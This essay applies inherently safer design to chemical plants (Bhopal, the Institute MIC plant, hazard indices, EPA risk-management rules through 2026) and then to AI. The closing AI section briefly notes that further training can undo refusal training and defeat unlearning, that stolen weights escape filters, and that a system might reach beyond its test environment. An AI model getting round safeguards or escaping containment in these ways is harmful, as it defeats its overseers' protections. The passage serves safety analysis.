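The choice at the Institute plant was less clear, because the alternatives differed in purity and waste as well as in safety. The 2008 explosion there happened 80 feet from an MIC tank, which escaped damage, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Outlines Study on Methyl Isocyanate* (2010). John Bresland, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said the blast could have ruptured the tank and released a cloud like the one at Bhopal. The board's investigators found that debris could have hit a vent pipe and released MIC despite the tank's shield. No other site in the United States stored MIC in large quantities.

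Bayer announced in August 2009 that it would cut the amount of MIC it stored by 80%. Congress provided $600,000 for a study of alternatives, and the National Research Council appointed a committee to carry it out. Broadly, Bayer could keep the existing process, make its pesticides without MIC, make MIC and use it immediately, or rearrange the equipment to store and move less of it.

Bayer told the committee that it knew of 29 ways to make MIC and had looked at four in more detail. The table compares those four with the process at Institute, based on the National Research Council's study.

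| Process | Main ingredients | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide (used at Institute) | Phosgene and methylamine | MIC of 99.9% purity | MIC stored as a liquid |
| DuPont | Methylamine and carbon monoxide | The plant uses the gas at once and stores none | More impurities, according to Bayer |
| Cyanate | Sodium or potassium cyanate and dimethyl sulphate | Already in use in Asia | Some storage, and about 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC |
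| Bayer | Diphenyl carbonate and dimethylurea | No chlorine or phosgene | Much phenol to recover |
| Enichem | Diphenyl carbonate and methylamine | Possible without phosgene | Phenol to recycle or dispose of |

DuPont's process, which the company ran in Texas, looks best for preventing a repeat of Bhopal. It still needs toxic carbon monoxide, but the obstacle at Institute was that impurities in the MIC could make the gypsum grains that carry the pesticide aldicarb clump and jam farmers' equipment. All four alternatives also make MIC as a gas, while the pesticide units at Institute used it as a liquid. Nobody had run any of the alternatives on the scale that Institute needed.

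Union Carbide gave up the older chloroformate process for carbaryl, which avoids MIC, because it was highly corrosive, yielded less and produced a lot of waste. An internal report put the yield from 1-naphthol at 86% with the old process and 92% with the MIC process that replaced it. These advantages are real, but they are hard to weigh against the danger of keeping a tank of MIC near people's homes.

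The committee concluded that no process was better than the others in every respect. Bayer's process put the surrounding community at higher risk because it stored MIC, but it also produced considerably less wastewater, which reduced the community's risk from polluted rivers. The same people therefore faced a small chance of disaster under one process and more lasting pollution under another.

The committee also criticised how Bayer made its choice. The company had reduced its stock of MIC, but its records contain no explicit assessment of whether it could minimize, substitute, moderate or simplify. Some of its documents on alternatives were undated handwritten notes, so the committee's comparison has gaps. The committee warned that a company that does not write down such reasoning is likely to forget it.

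The study came too late to influence the decision. While the committee was working, EPA cancelled aldicarb's registration, and Bayer said it would stop making certain pesticides in this family by the end of 2012. Residents sued in February 2011 to stop the plant from restarting MIC production. On 18 March Bayer announced that it would not restart, because after the delays it no longer expected to be ready for that year's growing season. The company removed the hazard for commercial and legal reasons, by giving up the product instead of finding a safer way to make it.

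### Scoring the routes to a chemical

The committee found no agreement on how to measure inherent safety. Engineers have proposed many indices, which score a process by assigning numbers to its hazards and combining them. Edwards and Lawrence published one of the first in 1993, and Lawrence explains and tests it in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes* (1996). They wanted to compare processes at the earliest stage of design, when chemists know the reactions but nobody has drawn up plans for the plant.

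They tried the index on six ways of making methyl methacrylate, the raw material of clear acrylic plastics such as Perspex. Each route has three to six reactions in sequence. The index scores seven factors, and a higher score means a greater hazard.

| Item | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 at 10 to 30°C | 10 at 900°C or more, or below –25°C |
| Pressure | 1 at up to about 6 atmospheres | 10 at about 400 to 540 atmospheres, and more above that |
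| Yield | 0 at 100% | 10 at less than 10% |
| Inventory | 1 at up to 250 tonnes | 10 at 80,000 to 100,000 tonnes |
| Toxicity, from the limit for workers' exposure | 0 if the limit is 1% of the air or more | 8 if it is below 0.001 parts per million |
| Flammability | 0 if it does not burn | 4 if it ignites and boils below 37.7°C |
| Explosiveness, from the range of mixtures with air that can explode | 1 for a range of less than 10 percentage points | 10 for 90 points or more |

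The calculation has four steps:

1. For each reaction, add the scores for temperature, pressure and yield. The sum is the process score.
2. For each chemical in the reaction, add the scores for inventory, toxicity, flammability and explosiveness. Keep only the highest sum, which is the chemical score.
3. Add the process score and the chemical score.
4. Add up the results for all the reactions in the route.

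The conventional route to methyl methacrylate goes through acetone cyanohydrin. Its first reaction makes hydrogen cyanide from methane, ammonia and oxygen at 1,200°C (which scores 10) and 3.4 atmospheres (1), with a yield of 64% (4), so the process score is 15. Hydrogen cyanide is the worst chemical present. It scores 1 for inventory and 4 each for flammability, explosiveness and toxicity, so the chemical score is 13 and the reaction scores 28. In the text of the example, Lawrence gives it 3 for toxicity, probably because its exposure limit of 10 parts per million is exactly on the border between two bands, but the results use 4.

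Lawrence then asked eight safety specialists, including Kletz, to rank the same routes by "gut feeling" within two hours. The last column of the table shows the resulting order.

| Route, by main raw material or intermediate | Reactions | Chemical score | Process score | Total | Specialists' place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 1 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 24 | 25 | 49 | 2 |
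| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 3 | 35 | 17 | 52 | 3 |
| Propylene | 4 | 39 | 28 | 67 | 6 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 4 | 49 | 30 | 79 | 4 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 58 | 45 | 103 | 5 |

On the index, the tertiary butyl alcohol route is the safest and the acetone cyanohydrin route the least safe. The specialists chose the same top three in the same order but ranked the other three differently. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.83, where 1 means identical orders. In a second questionnaire, the specialists scored each reaction separately, without seeing which route it belonged to. When Lawrence added up those scores, the order matched the index except that the propylene and propionaldehyde routes swapped places.

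This is encouraging for so simple a method, but the evidence is modest. Six routes are a small sample, and several panel members had links with Loughborough, Lawrence's own university. The panel members also said they knew about safety in general but had little practice in judging chemical routes at this stage. Two of them had rated the acetone cyanohydrin route as less hazardous because they had worked on such plants. Their experience may have shown them that companies can manage those hazards, or they may just have grown used to the hazards.

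### What the scores leave out

Much of the difference between the routes comes from the number of reactions. The totals divided by that number range only from about 16 to 20, with acetone cyanohydrin in the middle at 17. More reactions mean more equipment and more places to leak, but some specialists doubted that two reactions are always twice as hazardous as one. The second questionnaire does not settle this doubt, because Lawrence added up the reactions there too.

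The index is weakest on inventory, the quantity that Kletz cared about most. Every reactor in all six routes held less than 250 tonnes, so inventory always scored 1 and made no difference to the ranking. Yet all seven specialists who rated its importance gave it the highest mark. Lawrence had taken the scoring bands from an older index that also covered very large storage tanks. The amounts were also rough, because without better data Lawrence assumed that material stays in a reactor for an hour, when real reactions take anywhere from seconds to hours. The index left out storage, so it would not have counted the tank at Bhopal.

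The main objection is that adding a score for temperature to a score for toxicity assumes that a point represents the same amount of danger in each, and nobody has shown that it does. The specialists called this the "apples and pears" problem and asked, for example, whether 10 bar of pressure and a temperature of 300°C should count equally.

The choice of weights can change which route ranks best. If process conditions count double, the tertiary butyl alcohol route scores 25 + 2 × 22 = 69, and the ethylene route via methyl propionate scores 35 + 2 × 17 = 69. With any greater weight, the ethylene route ranks first. Acetone cyanohydrin ranks last whatever the weights, because it has the highest score on both parts. The index is therefore more useful for identifying a bad route than for choosing between good ones. Later researchers who reworked the same six routes also argued that the choice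 could well have been different if the index had not added unlike hazards together.

Lawrence's second version tries to avoid the problem by using deaths as a common unit. It estimates how many people a release from each part of the route might kill, then adjusts for how likely the release is and for factors that would change its effects. It also covers storage and the separation of products. Deaths are easier to compare than points, but the estimate needs more data, and some of the specialists doubted whether anyone could objectively judge the factors that would change a release's effects.

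Others have kept the points and looked for better ways to set the weights. Jiao and Xiang (2016) use the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare the factors two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. They describe this method as objective. It probably makes people's judgements more consistent, but the weights still come from those judgements. Sultana and Haugen (2022), in *Development of an inherent system safety index (ISSI)*, start instead from the characteristics of a system that would do no harm, and derive four smaller indices from them.

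The National Research Council committee thought that better weights would not be enough, because people legitimately disagree about them. An index with fixed weights hides this disagreement. For example, a plant's owner might accept a small risk of a spill that harms the neighbours to avoid a much larger risk of a fire in the plant. The neighbours might refuse, and the employees, who want to keep their jobs, might be somewhere in between.

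The committee suggested multi-attribute utility theory, a method in which each group states its own weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a process with stored MIC scores 2 out of 10 for protection against a toxic release and 8 for clean water, while one that uses MIC at once scores 9 and 4. If a person gives toxic releases a weight of *w* and water the remaining 1 – *w*, the totals are:

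stored MIC: 2*w* + 8(1 – *w*) = 8 – 6*w*

MIC used at once: 9*w* + 4(1 – *w*) = 4 + 5*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 4/11, or about 0.36. The plant without storage is the better choice for anyone who gives toxic releases more weight than that, and the other plant is better for anyone who gives them less. The owner and the neighbours may still disagree, but they can see that their disagreement is about the weight, not the chemistry. According to the committee, the chemical industry has hardly used such methods, partly because managers do not know them and partly because they fear the methods are too simple or too expensive.

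## Cost, timing and laws that require safer alternatives

Companies often keep a more hazardous design and add protection to it, even when engineers agree that another design is safer. This is largely because of the order in which they make decisions. Chemists choose a reaction in the laboratory, then engineers work out the flows and vessel sizes, and then they draw the pipes, valves and instruments. The most detailed safety reviews need those drawings, so they come after the company has settled the materials, the reaction and most of the inventory. An engineer who finds a hazard at that point can still add an alarm or a relief valve, but changing the chemistry would mean going back to the laboratory.

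Switching to a safer process is even harder once the plant is built. Suppose a hazardous process costs $100 million to build and a safer one costs $105 million, but the hazardous one also needs $2 million of protective equipment and $200,000 a year to maintain it. Ignoring interest, the protection costs $8 million over 30 years, so before construction the safer process is $3 million cheaper. After construction, the company has already paid for the hazardous process and its protective equipment, so switching would save only the $6 million of maintenance. It would cost up to $105 million, less the value of any equipment the company could reuse.

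Early choices therefore last a long time. Union Carbide adopted the methyl isocyanate process at Institute in 1978, and it was still running 30 years later under a different owner. In 1995 EPA suggested that companies should probably look for safer alternatives while designing new processes, and the National Research Council's study of Institute also favoured the early phases of design. Some changes are still possible later, especially cuts in storage. One American plant stopped storing methyl isocyanate within six months of Bhopal, but replacing a plant's main reaction usually takes longer.

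### Whether safer plants are cheaper

Kletz often argued that inherently safer plants cost less. A smaller vessel needs less steel and lighter foundations, and a plant with fewer hazards needs fewer alarms, valves and fire-fighting systems, so staff have less to test and repair over the decades. ICI's redesigned plant for separating liquefied gases was smaller and cheaper than the first design.

Kletz's examples probably overstate how often safer designs cost less, because companies seldom build the more expensive of two designs, and few records remain of safer designs that cost too much. The claim is most convincing for minimizing and simplifying, where the company buys less equipment. Substitution can raise or lower costs. Union Carbide's older route to carbaryl avoided methyl isocyanate, but it yielded less and corroded the equipment.

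Companies were slow to adopt inherently safer design, even if safer plants are often cheaper, according to Kletz's *Inherently Safer Design: The Growth of an Idea* (1996). Two other safety techniques had spread faster: the hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through the drawings asking what could go wrong in each part of the plant, and numerical risk assessment. Safety specialists could add both to the way a company already worked, whereas inherently safer design requires chemists, designers and business managers to change their own work, and to do it before the specialists usually arrive. Kletz also blamed companies' haste to get a plant running once they have decided to build it. A better idea then comes too late for that plant, and nobody develops it in time for the next.

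Nicholas Ashford, a professor of technology and policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put more weight on knowledge and incentives. In a 1993 study for EPA, *The Encouragement of Technological Change for Preventing Chemical Accidents*, he and his colleagues argued that companies analyse the hazards of their existing processes but seldom analyse the alternatives. Serious accidents are also rare, and other people bear part of the cost, so they count for little in managers' decisions. Ashford wanted companies to do a "technology options analysis" alongside the usual study of hazards.

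The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Training and earlier reviews might be enough if the main obstacle is habit, since safer designs would save companies money, but if companies lack an incentive, somebody outside has to supply one. Bayer's sparse records on alternatives at Institute fit Ashford's point about knowledge. The American plant that stopped storing methyl isocyanate after Bhopal fits the point about incentives, since its managers could evidently have done so earlier.

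### Duties to consider and duties to act

A law can require companies to look for safer alternatives or to adopt them. New Jersey requires only the search. Since 2008, every plant covered by the state's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act has had to review inherently safer technology and report the results to the state. A company may reject an option as infeasible if it explains why. Contra Costa County, which is near San Francisco and has several oil refineries, has had a stricter ordinance since the late 1990s. Refineries and chemical plants there must adopt inherently safer systems as far as feasible and justify in writing any conclusion that a system is not feasible.

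In 1990, in response to the Bhopal disaster, Congress told EPA to issue "reasonable regulations" that would prevent accidental releases "to the greatest extent practicable". The two phrases are in tension, and much of the later dispute is about how to balance them. In 1995 EPA asked for comments on requiring safer technology, but it imposed no such requirement for another two decades.

In 2013 an explosion at a fertilizer facility in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules. EPA published the resulting amendments to its Risk Management Program in January 2017. They required paper mills, oil refineries and chemical plants in the strictest of the program's three tiers to analyze safer technologies and alternatives and assess whether any inherently safer option was practicable, but not to adopt one. The Trump administration, which took office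 a week later, delayed the amendments. A federal court struck down the delay in August 2018, but EPA rescinded the analysis requirement in December 2019. Most of the key provisions never took effect, according to *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, EPA's page on the rule that followed.

That rule, published in March 2024, restored the analysis for refineries and chemical plants and for the first time obliged some of them to act. The duty to act covers a plant if any of these is true:

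- It is within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant that the program covers.
- It is a refinery that uses hydrofluoric acid to make alkylate.
- It has had a reportable accident since its last full hazard review.

Such a plant must adopt at least one safer measure after each analysis, but it does not have to remove any hazard. It can choose an inherently safer measure, a passive one such as a blast wall, or a combination of active and procedural measures that reduces the risk at least as much as a passive one would.

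EPA seems to have expected mostly modest measures, since it estimated that adopting them would cost 662 plants a total of $1.7 billion over ten years. Those plants include 43 refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, and converting these refineries alone would cost $2.15 billion, even at EPA's lowest estimate of $50 million each.

Six industry groups, including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute, petitioned EPA to reconsider the 2024 rule. EPA refused in December 2024, but announced in March 2025, under a new administration, that it would reconsider. On 24 February 2026 it proposed to require companies to analyse safer options only for new processes, no longer for existing ones, and to drop the duty to act on the results. The analysis requirement for new processes would cover every industry, not just refining and chemicals.

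| Law or rule | Who must look for safer options | Duty to adopt one | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Plants under the state's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act | No, but they must give reasons | In force |
| Contra Costa County | Refineries and chemical plants under the county ordinance | Yes, as far as feasible | In force |
| Federal, 2017 | Paper mills, refineries and chemical plants in the strictest tier | No | Rescinded in 2019 |
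| Federal, 2024 | Refineries and chemical plants in the strictest tier | At least one measure, at 662 plants | Plants must comply by 10 May 2027 |
| Federal, 2026 | New processes in the strictest tier, in any industry | No | Proposed |

No final rule had appeared by early December 2026. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected one before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). On 24 September Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that opposes the rule change, still described it as a proposal (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*). Companies therefore have about five months to meet a deadline that EPA wants to abolish. A final rule may not end the uncertainty. According to the law firm Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), each rewrite has led to significant litigation, most of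 which is still pending but dormant, and the firm expects the next rewrite to lead to more.

Officials of 19 states, the District of Columbia and Harris County, Texas, opposed the proposal on 11 May 2026 in *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). They calculate that it would cut the number of processes reviewed by 92%, from 4,429 to about 350 a year. That figure compares all existing processes with one year's new ones. Because companies have to repeat their hazard reviews at least every five years, the 2024 rule would produce about 8,900 analyses in ten years and the proposal about 3,500, a cut of roughly 60%. EPA also estimates that the cost of the analyses would fall by half, which is consistent with this smaller cut. The larger loss is that, under the proposal, no existing plant would have to look for a safer process or adopt a safer measure.

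### What the accident record can show

EPA has changed its mind twice about whether such duties prevent accidents, using much the same evidence. In 2019 it found that accident rates in places that already had such programs, including New Jersey, were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national duty would probably not reduce accidents. In 2022, after hearing from New Jersey's environmental regulators, it noted that the state had zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, too few to support any conclusion. It relied instead on case studies, the views of the Chemical Safety Board and other researchers, and its own technical judgement.

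The 2022 reading is better. Suppose New Jersey would have averaged one accident a year without its law, and the law halved the rate. The state should then have about five accidents in ten years instead of ten. But a state with no such law and an average of one accident a year would also have five or fewer in a decade about one time in 15, by luck alone. Over five years, it would have half its expected number or fewer about one time in eight. Real comparisons are harder, because nobody knows what New Jersey's rate would have been, and a state may pass a strict law because its plants are unusually dangerous.

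Counting accidents is also a poor test of inherently safer design, because it gives a fire that injures one worker the same weight as a toxic cloud that kills hundreds. A plant that cuts its inventory by nine-tenths may leak as often as before, but its worst leak is much smaller.

The 2026 proposal relies on a newer argument, that accidents are falling anyway. EPA gives the following numbers:

| Group of plants | Accidents in 2014 | Accidents in 2023 | Fall |
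|---|---|---|---|
| All plants in the program | 147 | 81 | 45% |
| Refineries and chemical plants in the strictest tier | 65 | 37 | 43% |
| Plants that the 2024 rule would oblige to act | 50 | 35 | 30% |

Elsewhere in the proposal, EPA says the figures in the top row cover only the strictest tier. Both descriptions can be right only if the other tiers had no accidents in those years. The number of registered plants also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the accident rate per plant fell by about 41%. That is still a large improvement, and it happened without any federal duty to analyse safer alternatives.

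It is less certain how much of the fall in accidents is real. State Attorneys General point out that companies report accidents late, as EPA acknowledged in 2022, so counts for the latest years are incomplete. The fall was also smallest among the plants that the 2024 rule singles out, though this may be partly because a recent accident is one of the criteria for singling out a plant, which inflates the group's later counts.

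EPA also argues that most of the 662 plants already manage their risks well, since about 72% of them had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. But the plants had only 184 accidents in total over those five years. If every plant had been equally dangerous and accidents had happened at random, about 76% of plants would have had none. The 72% figure therefore can't be used to tell whether the accident-free plants were well run or lucky.

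The same problem affects its argument about hydrofluoric acid. Six of the 43 refineries accounted for 89% of the accident costs in that group over ten years, and EPA infers that most of the others are managing the hazard effectively. That may be true, but if every refinery had the same one-in-70 chance of a very expensive accident each year, about six would have had one in a decade anyway. The accident record can't show whether those six managed the hazard worse or were just unlucky, and inspections would be a better way to find out.

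EPA adds, correctly but misleadingly, that most accidents with off-site effects happened at plants that the duty to act does not cover. The 662 covered plants are about 6% of those in the program but had 91 of the 335 such accidents, or 27%. Their rate per plant was about six times that of the other plants, although the list's bias towards plants with recent accidents must account for some of the difference.

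### The break-even calculation

Since nobody can measure how many accidents the 2024 rule would prevent, EPA asked how many it would have to prevent to justify its cost. The calculation is a single division:

share of damage the rule must prevent = yearly cost of the rule ÷ yearly accident damage

Adopting the safer measures would cost an estimated $168.7 million a year. From 2014 to 2023, accidents at the 662 plants caused an average of $277.57 million of damage a year, in 2022 dollars, so the measures would have to prevent 61% of that damage to cover their cost. Including the analyses that plants must do first raises the cost to $208.9 million and the share to 75%. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that the rule would prevent even half of the damage.

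The cost is about $316,000 a year for each plant, against average accident damage of $419,000, so a measure would have to prevent about three-quarters of the damage to cover its cost. A single added measure, such as a blast wall, is unlikely to prevent that much of the damage across all kinds of refinery accidents. On these numbers alone, EPA's case against the duty to act is strong.

But a footnote in the proposal acknowledges that the calculation puts no price on some damage. In 2024 EPA listed examples including lost productivity, the cost of emergency services, falling house prices, environmental harm and catastrophes. Catastrophes are the most important omission, because ten years is too short a period to include the worst accidents.

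If one accident per century at these plants killed 1,000 people, and each death were valued at $10 million, the expected damage would rise by $100 million a year. A separate assumption is that the other unpriced harms are as large as the priced ones. The table shows how each of these illustrative assumptions changes the share of all damage that the rule would have to prevent.

| Damage included | Damage per year | Share to prevent, safer measures only | Share to prevent, with analyses |
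|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's figure | $278 million | 61% | 75% |
| Plus one catastrophe a century | $378 million | 45% | 55% |
| Plus unpriced harm equal to the priced harm | $555 million | 30% | 38% |
| Plus both | $655 million | 26% | 32% |

Even in the bottom row, one measure per plant has to achieve a lot, so a supporter of the rule has to believe that catastrophes are more likely than in that row, or that the measures work unusually well against them. It is reasonable to expect that of measures that shrink an inventory, but much less so of an extra alarm.

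Other omissions affect the result in both directions. Some of the 662 plants are on the list because they had an accident, so their past damage probably overstates their future damage, which makes the rule look better than it is. But if some safer measures pay for themselves, as Kletz expected, the true cost is lower than the estimate.

Accident costs also vary widely among the 662 plants. EPA puts them at $31.8 million per refinery over the ten years for the 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid, or about $1.4 billion in total. These refineries are about 6% of the plants but account for roughly half the damage. The figure appears to cover accidents anywhere in those refineries, not only in the units that use the acid. At such a refinery, a safety measure of average cost would pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of the damage. A duty limited to these refineries might therefore pass the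 test that the 2024 rule fails, though the total depends heavily on a few very expensive accidents, and the next decade's could happen elsewhere.

### Who has to prove what

The objections of 11 May 2026 concern both the accident numbers and the law. State Attorneys General argue that Congress passed the 1990 law to prevent rare disasters, so a fall in the yearly number of accidents is irrelevant. They also argue that this fall doesn't make further prevention less practicable. EPA replies, in effect, that regulations must also be reasonable, and that it shouldn't impose large costs on whole industries without data showing that the rules work. When the data can't settle the question, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof, and the statute contains wording that supports each side.

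Community, health and environmental groups make a similar case in Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026). They write that from 2004 to 2025, accidents at plants in the program injured more than 20,150 people or sent them for medical treatment, and more than 764,000 had to evacuate or shelter indoors. They also cite an EPA estimate that 177 million Americans live in an area that a worst-case release could reach, although any one release would affect only a small part of such an area. The groups don't think companies will put safety ahead of profit unless the law makes them.

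These totals show that accidents are common, but not that analysing safer alternatives would prevent them. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths since 2004, about a twentieth of the lowest estimate for Bhopal, so no accident in twenty-two years of American records was comparable to the disaster that led to the law. The existing rules may have worked, or such disasters may be too rare to appear in a record of this length.

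The stronger objection to the proposal is that EPA wants companies to analyse safer options when designing a new process, when changes cost least, but the hazards that exist now are in old plants. State Attorneys General say that most chemical accidents happen at plants that have been running for decades. The owner of such a plant has a financial reason to keep repairing it. A periodic review would at least show whether anyone had invented a safer process since the plant was built. The company could then switch when the old equipment needed replacing anyway, which is the one time in an old plant's life when the cost comparison is more like the one before construction.

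For existing plants, EPA would instead rely on enforcement. If a plant has an accident or a weak prevention program, the agency could require safer technology through a legal settlement or order. This would put the cost on the plants with the worst records, and EPA describes a past accident as one of the best predictors of future ones. The state officials answer that this approach means waiting for somebody to get hurt. They also object that EPA might look only at the circumstances of the past accident, when the plant's next one could have a different cause.

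EPA points out that if a refinery must adopt what it finds practicable, it has a reason to consider fewer of the expensive options, even if they would be more effective. A company can also call an unwelcome option impracticable, and regulators seldom know the process well enough to argue. The 2024 rule limits this problem by requiring only one measure, but that lets a company choose the cheapest. New Jersey avoids the problem by requiring companies only to consider options, so they lose little by assessing them honestly.

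EPA asked for comments on some compromises. One would keep the duty to act only for plants at "heightened risk", such as those that had hidden an accident, injured people outside the site or committed several serious violations. Another would let a company ask the head of the agency for an exemption if it could show that it was managing the risk another way.

The agency also wants to collect information from companies that design new processes on which safer options they considered, which they adopted, and whether cost or technical difficulty ruled out the rest. This information could help test Ashford's view that companies don't know their alternatives and Kletz's view that the safer choice is often cheaper. It could not establish whether the analyses prevent accidents, because every new process would have one, leaving no similar group without one for comparison.

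## What inherent safety would mean for an AI system

A chemical company looking for a safer alternative knows which hazard it wants to eliminate, such as a tank of methyl isocyanate or a hydrofluoric acid catalyst. The hazard in an AI system is less obvious. The researchers who first applied inherently safe design to AI wanted to remove a cause of the system's mistakes, while more recent proposals would remove some of its abilities.

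### How the idea reached AI

The idea spread beyond the chemical industry partly through philosophers of engineering. In *Safe Design* (2006), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson drew on bridges, ships and nuclear waste, and described inherently safe design as a first step in which hazards are "excluded rather than just enclosed". Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, then collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories:

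- Inherently safe design leaves the hazard out.
- Safety reserves make a structure stronger than it should ever need to be.
- Safe fail means that a system does no harm when it stops working, as when a fuse blows.
- Procedural safeguards include audits, training and posted warnings.

Hansson argues that engineers should prepare for uncertainty as well as risk. They can estimate how often a familiar valve sticks, but not the chance of a failure that nobody has foreseen. He imagines a ship calculated to be so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. He argues that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. Lifeboats are an added protection, but the same reasoning supports leaving a hazard out of the design.

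Machine learning programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the four categories to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). His example of inherently safe design was an airship without hydrogen, as opposed to one with equipment to stop the hydrogen from igniting. He thought the hazard to exclude from machine learning was a pattern that holds in the training data but not where people will use the system.

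*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) repeats a programmer's story about such a quirk. After about an hour of training, a program seemed to classify images very well. The programmer got suspicious and found that the images came from two databases, one slower than the other. The program had learned to tell the images apart by how long each took to arrive.

Varshney suggested using models simple enough for people to read, so that they can find and remove such quirks. He also suggested leaving out any input with no causal link to the outcome, such as the arrival time of an image. He accepted that a model might then score worse on standard tests, but thought the trade-off worthwhile in medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

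The other three categories also have counterparts in AI. Developers can train a model for bad conditions instead of average ones (a safety reserve), have it pass doubtful cases to a person (safe fail), or open its code and data to public audit (a procedural safeguard).

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, added that explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that the model uses. This resembles CCPS's requirement that a safer feature be inseparable from the process. The explanation is separable, because the model would make the same decisions without it.

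### Mistakes and abilities

Varshney's proposals protect people from a model's mistakes but do little to stop someone from using its correct answers to do harm. A model that predicts how poisonous a new compound would be could meet both of Varshney's conditions by using rules that anyone can read and only inputs with a causal link to the result. Its accuracy would make it more useful to a poisoner. Conversely, developers could keep every text about poisons out of a model's training and still produce an opaque model that makes many mistakes.

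The two proposals therefore address different hazards. Both can claim the name, since a design is only ever inherently safer against a named hazard.

Abilities became a more pressing concern with general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that these models are useful because they acquire broad knowledge and skills. They can also acquire abilities that nobody specifically wanted. A hazardous capability is an AI system's ability to do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as making a biological weapon.

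*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies to such models an order of preference from an international safety standard: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The paper puts measures that act on the training data at the top of its own list and compares them to inherently safe design. The main such measure is data filtering, which removes selected material from the text before training so that the model does not learn it.

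### Sorting AI measures into the four categories

In this version of the analogy, the model is the plant and the hazardous capability is a toxic material. Like chlorine in a sound tank, the capability does no harm until it is released, meaning that a person or the system itself uses it. The chemical engineers' four categories apply as follows.

| Category | In a chemical plant | In an AI system | What it depends on |
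|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | A process without the toxic material | Training that never gives the model the capability | The capability not arising from the remaining text |
| Passive | A dike around a tank | No internet connection, no tools for running code, no link to laboratory equipment | Nobody connecting them |
| Active | A gas detector that closes a valve | Filters that block harmful requests or answers, and monitors that alert staff | Recognising the problem and responding in time |
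| Procedural | Operating instructions | Usage rules and checks on who the customers are | People following the rules |

By Hendershot's test, a feature is inherent if nobody can undo it without changing the process. An operator can switch off a filter, connect a system to the internet or ignore a usage rule without changing the model. Restoring a missing capability requires further training, which changes the model. But that training may be far cheaper than rebuilding a chemical plant, so whether the capability's absence counts as "permanent" depends on how much training is needed to restore it.

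The passive measures protect against only some kinds of harm. A system with no internet connection can't break into anyone's network by itself, but a person can still read its advice and act on it.

AI researchers have arrived at a similar classification through work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "inability" arguments from those that rely on control measures or on the system's good behaviour. An inability argument has to hold even if the system runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. This is much like assuming that a tank's entire contents escape and asking how far the gas would travel.

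### Hard cases

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. This counts as added protection because it changes how the model responds without removing the capability, and a small amount of further training can undo it. It does not meet the Ford Motor Company safety principle that an article in CEP (2014) describes as "can't rather than don't", because the model is still able to comply with harmful requests.

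Unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training, is harder to classify. If it really removed the knowledge, it would be inherent, just as emptying a tank can make a chemical plant inherently safer. But the methods so far seem mostly to hide the knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) reports that researchers have defeated leading methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Unlearning of this kind is better classed as added protection, even though it involves no separate device.

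A developer can also withhold the model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model, and anyone can get a copy if the model is open-weight. If people can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can filter requests and block misusers, but the model still has the capability. Withholding is therefore a passive barrier, with procedures to keep it intact.

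Theft of the weights would be a common-cause failure, because the thief could run the model without the developer's filters, monitors or usage rules, and could train away its refusals. Withholding a model also does not prevent harm that starts inside the company. Korzekwa argues that the public risk from advanced AI begins during development, because a system might gain access to things outside its test environment before release.

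Z.AI, the Chinese company whose staff wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access. The company published the weights, a step that cannot be reversed, only after finishing its safety evaluations. The stages gave it time to find problems, but as far as the account shows, they changed who could use the model's capabilities and not the capabilities themselves.

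A narrow model, built for one task from data about that task, lacks most hazardous capabilities even if nobody filters its training data. A chess program can't explain how to make a poison, so it is inherently safer than a chatbot in that respect. But this safety comes from what the training data leaves out, so a narrow model can still be hazardous. A model trained only on virology papers would be narrow, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses such papers as an example of data that might make a model more helpful for harmful biology.

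### The argument for leaving a capability out

The case for making AI systems inherently safer can be set out in the same way as Kletz's case for avoiding hazards:

1. To do certain kinds of harm with an AI system, a person, or the system itself, needs the system to have a particular capability.
2. If the system lacks that capability, a criminal can't misuse it and the system can't apply it to the wrong end, whatever happens to the filters and rules.
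3. Developers can leave the capability out and still have a system worth using.

Developers should therefore leave hazardous capabilities out where they can, instead of training them in and guarding them.

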